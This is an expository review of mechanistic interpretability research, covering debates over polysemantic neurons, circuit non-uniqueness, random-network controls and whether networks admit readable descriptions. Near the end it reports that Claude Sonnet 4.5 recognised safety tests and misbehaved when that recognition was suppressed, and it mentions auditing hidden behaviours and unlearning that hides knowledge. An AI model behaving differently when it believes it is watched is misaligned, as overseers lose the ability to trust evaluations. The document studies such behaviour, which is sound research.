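All these methods except the study of arithmetic neurons look for new units because neurons seemed unsuitable. The standard example is from *Zoom In*, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that several separate features can each activate the neuron. If networks use one neuron for several features because they have more features than neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, researchers have to untangle the features before they can study them.

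Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has changed his mind about the neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire on 15 October 2026, he argued that the neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

It is easy to think of something that cats and cars have in common, so the V-shape reading should also predict how the neuron responds to other images, and it does. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cat legs, which were part of the original description, fit less obviously. Head Topics'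 *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and then, as training continues, to offshoots of it. One neuron in a language model responded at first to the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated meanings. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings in web addresses, which turned out to be encoded "pr" words.

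A network that runs out of neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things if superposition is the explanation, but for similar things, in coarser categories, if Cammarata's account is right. To test this, he trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99% to 100% were in the improved ones, with no change in the size of the model or its training data. The smaller versions had neurons for cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

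He also withdraws the circuit that *Zoom In* offered as direct evidence of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

This is a serious challenge to the historical evidence, and it is more persuasive because he helped to produce that evidence. It doesn't affect the mathematics of superposition, since small networks can compute with shared neurons, and some do. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also offers contrary evidence from the same image model. It reports that sparse autoencoders split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and found curve detectors that nobody had found among the neurons. But splitting a neuron doesn't show that its meanings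 were unrelated. One could split a V-shape detector into cleaner features for pointed cats and pointed cars without either description being wrong.

### Why 90% and 1.7% are not comparable

The essay's estimate for language models drew the most attention. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

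The term "pole" comes from the way neurons in recent language models work. Each has two sets of weights, a gate g and an "up" vector u, and multiplies their results:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two ends can have different meanings. The audit counts each end separately, so a neuron with one meaning at each end counts as two successes, though a stricter audit might count it as one polysemantic neuron.

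Many readers compared the 90% with a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023, which found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In that project, the language model GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. It then had to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. For 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, the predictions captured more than half of the variance. Almost everything about the two figures differs, including what they count:

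| | 2023 project | 2026 audit | 2026 recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B | GPT-2 XL |
| Unit | Neuron | One end of a neuron | Neuron |
| Examined | All 307,200 | Preliminary samples | Random sample of 500 |
| What counts | Explanation predicts over half the variance | One main job | One main meaning |
| Result | 1.7% | About 90% | About 70% |

The third column, from Hindustan Times, is the fairest comparison because it uses the original model, so newer models can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Chance can't explain it either, since with 500 neurons it would move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. But the rise reflects both better tools and an easier criterion. The criterion is easier because a person can correctly name a neuron's main meaning even when a short description predicts its exact activations badly. These figures don't show how much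 each change contributed.

Cammarata puts little weight on the exact number, which he says depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what one counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons had no arbitrary mixtures in their strong activations, but he calls these samples relatively small. He included a score only because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he describes the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

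### What the technical paper measured

Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. Cammarata is a co-author, but the results come from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so they do not confirm the 90% audit. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, in which only some groups of neurons run for each token.

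Their first finding is that the model depends mostly on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. However, a 2.9% rise in loss is not the same as a 2.9% drop in capability, for the reason Bushnaq gave about autoencoders, and the removed activations could matter more on some inputs than on others.

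Tigges and colleagues then looked at what neurons do as well as what activates them. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones it affected, and grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, though spelling could connect these two modes, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado".

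Their tests of the written descriptions are the nearest thing to a repeat of the 2023 project:

- A judge model that had read a neuron's description could tell, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate the neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a vague description such as "places in the western United States" would also separate Colorado passages from most random ones.
- The judge model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers removed the neuron and put these predictions in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
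- From the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description has to be substantially right for this to work, though success doesn't show that nothing else activates the neuron.

The second test is the most relevant to reading a network as a circuit, because it uses the description inside the model. The result is good for a short English description, but the 73% figure applies only to strong activations. If descriptions replaced many neurons at once, their errors would probably build up, as they do when researchers insert several autoencoders.

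Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provided independent support. A neuron's effect is its activation times one fixed vector, so it always pushes the model in the same direction or its opposite, however many inputs activate it. The paper used the Jacobian lens to read these vectors. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, although its unrelated inputs make it look polysemantic. In the paper's samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

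They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can interpret the individual neurons even though none of them stores the whole fact. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' results on circuits built from ordinary neurons.

### What would still be missing

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This disagreement is hard to settle because a neuron like the John neuron has two meanings when judged by its inputs but one when judged by its output. The input-based description is needed to monitor what a model is reading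 about, and the output-based one to trace how it produced a word.

Cammarata thinks the question matters less than it seems. In a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he says he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", the part of a program that decides which instructions run next. A neuron often lets some signals into a region of the network and keeps others out. This is the closest his view comes to the old picture of neurons as logic gates, though his gates are graded and are usually described in English rather than by truth tables.

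Understanding a model requires explaining how its neurons combine into circuits, which labelling each neuron would not do. Head Topics attributes this objection to Nanda, while SingularityHub attributes it to Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which form about 1.3 trillion pairs in different layers that might interact. Most of those interactions are presumably negligible, but even perfect labels wouldn't identify which ones matter. Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing. This is plausible but has not yet been shown.

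Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Researchers would never discover this by checking each neuron separately. Shared codes in small networks pose the same problem, because their meaning depends on which neurons are active together.

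In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the companion paper, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether descriptions of neurons hold up on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and on puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt itself. The author proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than a person could by just reading the prompt. On ordinary text, the label "Colorado" for a neuron that turns on in a passage about Colorado doesn't meet this standard.

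Some practical uses don't need a complete understanding of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for comparing a model before and after further training, where they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also gave some evidence that most of the tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, hide that knowledge rather than remove it.

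## Testing the methods where the answer is known

Researchers who explain an unfamiliar network have no known answer to check against, and a wrong explanation can look sensible and pass several tests. It therefore helps to try the same methods on systems whose workings are already known, such as the networks that Tracr compiles from programs, and on systems that can't contain the mechanism in question, such as networks with random weights. If a method finds the mechanism in a random network too, finding it in a trained network is little evidence that it is there.

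### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and other early home computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. These include registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which contains adders. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

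Jonas and Kording worked with a simulation of the chip, in which they could record and alter all 3,510 transistors. As examples of behaviour they used the opening seconds of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Most of their analyses gave results that would look respectable in a paper about brains:

| Analysis | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store a state and some that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type, and the groups don't explain how it computes |
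| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The examples shown have no direct connection to brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms similar to those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Registers influence the accumulator, which is true | In one game, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
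| Summarise all activity as six signals | Some match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This reveals little about how the chip processes instructions |

They also ran the equivalent of an ablation study, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two, 186 for only one, and the rest for none.

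No part of the chip is specific to a game, so none of those 186 transistors is a "Donkey Kong transistor". If only one of the games has to carry a 1 in a certain position while it starts up, a transistor that handles this carry will seem specific to that game, but it does the same job in any program that needs the carry.

More data would not have helped Jonas and Kording, who already had the complete wiring diagram and a simulation that produced about 1.5 gigabytes of recordings per second. In Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), an engineer comes to understand a radio by tracing its circuit diagram, but this isn't enough for a processor, because a list of connections among thousands of transistors doesn't show which of them form an adder. The list also doesn't show which way influence runs, so *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022)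 used single-transistor interventions on the same chip to establish cause and effect, providing known answers for checking other methods.

The recordings were also hard to interpret because a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more by controlling which code the chip was running, for example by repeating a single arithmetic operation. Knowing in advance that the chip contained adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for them.

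### Is a chip a fair comparison?

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, because the two differ in many ways, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist offers such a reason. Engineers design the layers of a computer separately, so programmers can ignore the transistors and chip designers can ignore the games. Learning changes a brain or a neural network gradually, according to how well the whole system performs, and this may tie its parts more closely to things in the outside world. The neuroscientist points out that researchers do find many interpretable units in language models and can steer the models by altering them.

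This objection is a good reason not to conclude from the chip that interpretability must fail. Language-model researchers can also choose prompts that isolate one behaviour, which is close to what Jonas and Kording wanted to do with code. But the objection explains only why a unit's activity might have a meaning, not how the units combine to produce an answer. The essay concedes that nobody has a thorough mechanistic account of brains or language models.

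### 45,543 readings of one XOR network

The methods found too little in the microprocessor study, but they can also find too much. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the researchers searched it in two ways.

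First, the researchers looked for circuits in the network and then interpreted them. They ran every possible subset of neurons and connections as a separate network, and 85 of these circuits gave the right answer on all the test data. For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate that matched its activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

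Second, Méloux and colleagues started from a known algorithm and looked for it in the network, using a test called an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm computes OR and NAND (which is off only when both inputs are on) and combines them with AND, and suppose a particular neuron seems to hold the OR. The researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 0 and records that neuron's activation, then runs the network on 0 and 0 with the recorded activation copied in. In the algorithm, OR is now 1 and NAND is still 1, so the network should output 1. A perfect score means that the network and the algorithm agree for every such pair of inputs. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms, but they found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to parts of the network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

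Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

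### One circuit with 24 readings

These counts need some care, because many of the readings are close relatives. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, with the cut-off that each reading uses to decide when a neuron is on. The circuit has two neurons in its first hidden layer (P and Q), two in its second (R and S), and an output neuron. The cut-offs imply these activations:

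| Neuron | Neither input on | One input on | Both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | above 0.321 | −0.003 to 0.321 | below −0.003 |
| Q | above 0.693 | 0.230 to 0.693 | below 0.230 |
| R | 0.151 to 0.397 | below 0.151 | above 0.397 |
| S | 0.777 to 0.987 | above 0.987 | below 0.777 |
| Output | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |

Each hidden neuron has three levels, but a logic gate has only two. If the middle level of P counts as on, P is a NAND gate. If it counts as off, P is a NOR gate, which is on only when neither input is. The same choice for the other neurons leads to readings such as these:

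- R is on when the inputs are equal, and the output is NOT R.
- R is on when both inputs are on, S is on when exactly one is, and the output copies S.

Both readings match the activations and give the right answer on all four inputs. But they can't both be right, because if someone forces S to a low value, the output should stay the same under the first reading and turn off under the second.

The 24 readings contain only six ways of deciding when the neurons are on. Each comes in four versions, whose gates differ only on combinations of neuron states that never occur. For example, if P is NAND and Q is NOR, P is never off while Q is on, because that would require both inputs to be on and off at once. A researcher could create such combinations by setting the neurons directly, which might eliminate some versions.

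Much of the ambiguity in this circuit comes from describing each neuron as either 0 or 1. If we used three levels per neuron, we wouldn't need to choose among the cut-offs. We would still have to choose which circuit to describe, since this network has 59 that give the right answers, with 114,230 readings in total.

### Accepting several explanations, or testing harder

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique if they help people predict or control a network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison works only when the explanations make the same predictions about everything someone plans to do with the network. The two readings above predict different results for a simple intervention, so someone who wanted to edit S could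 not use them interchangeably.

Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation, but in these experiments simplicity didn't single one out. A third is to use stricter tests. The interchange test checks only the final output, so an explanation can score perfectly and still be wrong about the steps in between. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with generally accepted explanations. They altered each system or its explanation so that the two no longer matched. Only causal measures reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when the interventions included the parts that the explanation leaves out.

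Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, is the average difference between what the explanation predicts after an intervention and what the system does. It passed every test and can give a stable result with as few as 30 interventions. But the researchers wrote the mapping between each system and its explanation by hand, and for a trained network someone has to find it first.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to decide whether two networks share an explanation without saying what it is. Their principle is that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those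 of the other network. If p is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is at least as similar, the score is

1 − |2p − 1|

Networks with the same explanation should be hard to tell apart, so p should be about 1/2 and the score about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, p is 1 and the score is 0.

They first tried this on transformers whose methods they had programmed themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. So the score reflects degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

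On the task of choosing "Mary" over "John", the average score between GPT-2 models and Pythia models, another family of language models, was 0.13. Within the two families, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit for the GPT-2 models and a different one for the Pythia models. If the result holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But Sun and Toneva made the variants using circuits that others had already found, so a mistake in those circuits could affect the score. The method also can't be used to determine which of two interpretations of the same network is correct.

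### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some combinations of activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance, even though the model had learned nothing about reviews. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to attribute to chance because even a random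 network passes on some information about the words it receives.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones.

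A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers marked tokens in a set of passages and asked the language model to use the description to pick the passages where the marked tokens were those that activated the feature. Scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest. Measures of how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were broadly similar for trained and random versions.

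As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the description scores fell to about chance. So a good score may require little more than representing the same word consistently, which a random network can do.

The features themselves did differ. Many of those from random networks were active on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

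H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that is active equally often on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise. But high entropy alone doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because the control with random vectors also had high entropy.

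These results show that a high average score is evidence of learned computation only if it clearly exceeds the score for a random network. They don't show that the features found in trained models are illusions. An earlier study of models trained on chess games did find a clear difference, with autoencoders recovering much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

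Causal tests have a similar weakness if the mapping between a network and an algorithm can take any form. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild conditions, such a mapping can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such mappings produce explanations even for random networks.

If a layer's activations are different for every input, a complicated enough mapping can work out the input from the activations and calculate any variable in the algorithm. For interventions, it can match each combination of the algorithm's variables with some activation from which the later layers happen to give the required answer. The network then passes the interchange test even if it doesn't compute these variables itself, because the mapping computes them.

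Researchers therefore usually restrict the mapping, for example to directions in the space of activations. This makes a good fit more informative, but an intervention along a direction can still activate a pathway that normal inputs never use. Defenders of the method reply that the intervention predicts and controls the output. That is enough to steer a model, but not to describe how it normally works.

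Even without a flexible mapping, a network may have several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. Suppose either of two pathways is enough for a model to choose the right name. A method that removes parts one at a time will discard the pathway it tests first, because the second still gives the right name, and will then keep the second. Reversing the order gives a different circuit with the same score.

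This may be one reason discovered circuits vary with minor experimental choices and often fail to generalise, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports. Small changes to inputs can also radically change the explanations that interpretability methods produce. If rewording a prompt leaves the task the same but yields a different circuit, either the model uses another mechanism for the new wording or the method has returned another of several adequate circuits. To tell which, a researcher would have to test each circuit on both wordings and intervene on the parts that each one leaves out, because comparing the two diagrams isn't enough. Certified circuits protect against a limited number of changes to the set of examples, but not against rewording all of them.

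## Whether intelligence has a description people can read

Better tests can help researchers choose between rival explanations of a network, but not if every accurate explanation is too long for anyone to read. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of the most capable networks. They argue largely from analogy, because nobody has a complete explanation of even a small language model.

### Knowledge that has no summary

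Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, use this contrast to argue that a trained network may have no short description. They think the rules of good Go play have a heavy tail, meaning that any small set of them leaves out much of what a player needs. People have long tried to reduce Go to instruction books, largely without success.

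Lillicrap and Kording expect a more general intelligence to be even harder to compress, because so much of what it knows is particular. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. They know similar facts about roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and hardly any of these facts follow from general principles. The code that trains a network, by contrast, fits on a few screens, so we may be able to understand how a network learns but not what it has learned.

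Lillicrap and Kording partly blame the enormous number of possible games of Go, but a game with a huge number of positions can have a short winning strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 heaps of up to 1,000 objects, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ positions. Yet the whole strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. So the size of Go doesn't show that it has no short strategy. The only evidence that it has none is that people have looked for one and failed.

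The point about balloons is harder to answer, but having many separate facts may not make a description much harder to read. Nobody can summarise an encyclopedia without losing most of it, but people still use one easily by looking up one entry at a time. Judgements that depend on thousands of small considerations at once, as evaluating a Go position may, are a more serious problem.

### Length against error

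According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, people who believe interpretability is impossible usually assume that how well a network works conflicts with how easily people can interpret it. Hendrycks and Hiscott give a version of this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can easily keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

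But the size of the weights is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. The modular-addition transformer has about 227,000 parameters, yet the function it learned fits on one line. Engineers could replace that network with a much smaller program, so the inference is sound in this case, but nobody could have told from the file size whether such a program existed. A kilobyte is also too strict a limit on what people can understand, since mathematicians understand proofs that they could never hold in short-term memory.

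We can state the trade-off between a description's length and its accuracy exactly. Let L(ε) be the length of the shortest description that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Allowing more errors never rules a description out, so L(ε) can only fall or stay the same as ε grows. Any description shorter than L(0) must make mistakes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note the close analogy with rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can convey a signal within a given error.

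What matters is how steeply the curve falls. Suppose that in one domain each new rule halves the remaining errors, while in another the share of errors left after k rules is k^(−1/4), which gives a heavy tail:

| Rules in the description | Errors left if each rule halves them | Errors left with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 56% |
| 100 | practically none | 32% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 10% |
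| 100,000,000 | practically none | 1% |

Ten rules describe the first domain almost completely, while a hundred rules for the second still leave about a third of the errors. Nobody knows which domain a large language model resembles more. Each description that researchers find puts an upper bound on L(ε), but showing that no shorter one exists requires a lower bound, and theorists can prove very few lower bounds for networks with several layers.

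Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the errors may fall on unusual cases, where the risks often are. This is a good reason not to rely on an average error, but it also counts against representation engineering, the method they prefer, because one pattern for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit. Representation engineering looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behavior, for example to make it more honest.

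They defend this top-down approach by pointing out that meteorologists don't track individual molecules. Lillicrap and Kording reject a similar comparison between brains and gases. Temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and keep traces of the animal's whole life. So people who doubt that circuits will explain intelligence disagree about whether a coarser description would do better.

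### Readable statements from an unreadable network

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that people will ever interpret what happens inside neural networks. The Spanish-language site Xataka quotes him as saying in October 2024 that the reasons are fundamental, although research may provide some interesting clues. He would rather have AI reach its answers through a process that breaks down into interpretable parts.

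In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes a "scientist AI" that would express latent variables, the causes that nobody observes directly, as statements in natural language. A network would learn to estimate P(Y | X, D), the probability of a statement Y given context X and all the data D. A doctor could ask how likely it is that a patient has pneumonia, without looking for a pneumonia direction in the activations.

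People could read the statements, but the network that assigns the probabilities might be as opaque as any other. The plan therefore depends on those probabilities being honest. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system can be trained to be honest, partly by changing the training objective. If he is right, people could follow the system's reasoning without understanding its mechanism. But checking whether the training had worked by examining the network's internals would require the kind of interpretation he doubts is possible.

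### What generalisation implies

The main argument for optimism is that networks can correctly answer inputs that were not in their training data. The modular-addition network, for example, correctly added nearly all of the 8,938 pairs it was not trained on. With a 1 in 113 chance of guessing each answer, the chance of guessing them all would be about 1 in 2^61,000. The network must have learned a regularity that connects the pairs, and a description of that regularity can replace the list of answers.

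One speaker in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* thinks that most published interpretability work is very bad but that good work is feasible. The speaker also cites generalisation as evidence that single neurons are not the basic variables of a network's computation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility. An ideal pendulum has structure because one equation and the starting conditions reproduce its whole motion. The natural world also has structure, which training data inherit, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns that structure. In their view, a network's internal mechanism is already an explanation of its behaviour, so researchers have to extract the explanation rather than invent one.

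This shows that the network compressed something, but not that the result is short or readable. Suppose a network with 25 million weights of 32 bits trains on a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The weights take up 800 million bits. Each label carries at most about 10 bits, so the million labels carry at most about 10 million. Anyone who already has the photographs can rerun the training code with the same labels and random seed and get the same network, provided the computer repeats every step exactly. Given the photographs, the network therefore has an exact description about 80 times shorter than its weights. But this description is a recipe for making the network and doesn't explain how the network recognises a dog.

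A network can also generalise without a short algorithm. Language models add unfamiliar numbers correctly by combining many heuristics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on many faulty heuristics. Isolated facts don't generalise, since knowing the capital of France doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Australia.

Even a short explanation might use concepts that no person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. Their principle of Explanatory Optimism holds, in its strong form, that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligence, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. They do not argue that the principle is true, but they think interpretability research would face insurmountable obstacles without at least the weak form.

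They compare the principle to the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other. The comparison gives it little support, because simulating something is not the same as understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could simulate any language model by hand and know its output without knowing why the model produced it.

### One part at a time

People understand many things that nobody could take in as a whole, and Eric Ho argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that neural networks can be understood this way too, though his company, Goodfire, has a stake in the answer. Biologists have learned a great deal by studying organisms at several levels, despite imperfect measurements. Neural network researchers, by contrast, can record every activation and run as many controlled experiments as their computers allow.

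This access also weakens an analogy that Hendrycks and Hiscott draw with human intuition. They point out that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another. But researchers can inspect a network's neurons, which a driver can't do with her own.

Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt at "the biology of AI". Neither evolution nor training selects for things people can understand, yet biology has been very fruitful without a complete account of any organism.

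How well this works for networks depends on how strongly their parts interact. A model with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs. If each part affects only 20 others, a reader has at most 200,000 connections to study and can start almost anywhere. If most pairs matter, nobody can understand one part without understanding the others.

The evidence is mixed. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart needed only a small share of its pieces for a typical token, but one pronoun required 150 of them once the circuit had to withstand interference from the other pieces. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying parts involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite a neuron in BERT that seemed to follow a clear pattern on one dataset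 but responded to different kinds of sentences on another. An explanation of one part may therefore hold only in the setting where researchers tested it.

### Useful understanding or complete explanations

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Methods such as sparse autoencoders make approximation errors that show no sign of going away, models can compensate when researchers remove a part, and inherently readable models seem unlikely to become cheap enough to compete. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses work that researchers can check on today's models.

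The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed never to misbehave in certain safety tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to get a direction v associated with this recognition. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations h while the model ran:

h′ = h − αv

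The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when the researchers partly suppressed the recognition. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, and the researchers' understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete. The DeepMind team acknowledges that in work like this it is hard to rule out that a change in behaviour is a side effect of the intervention.

The team drew a similar lesson from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations, but learned more by trying them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but the prediction was mostly false. The team thinks people should judge complete reverse engineering by practical results as well, though it doesn't call the goal useless.

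In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that planning around practical results steers researchers away from deep discoveries, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before working it out. Another commenter answers that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) also objects to judging interpretability by downstream measures.

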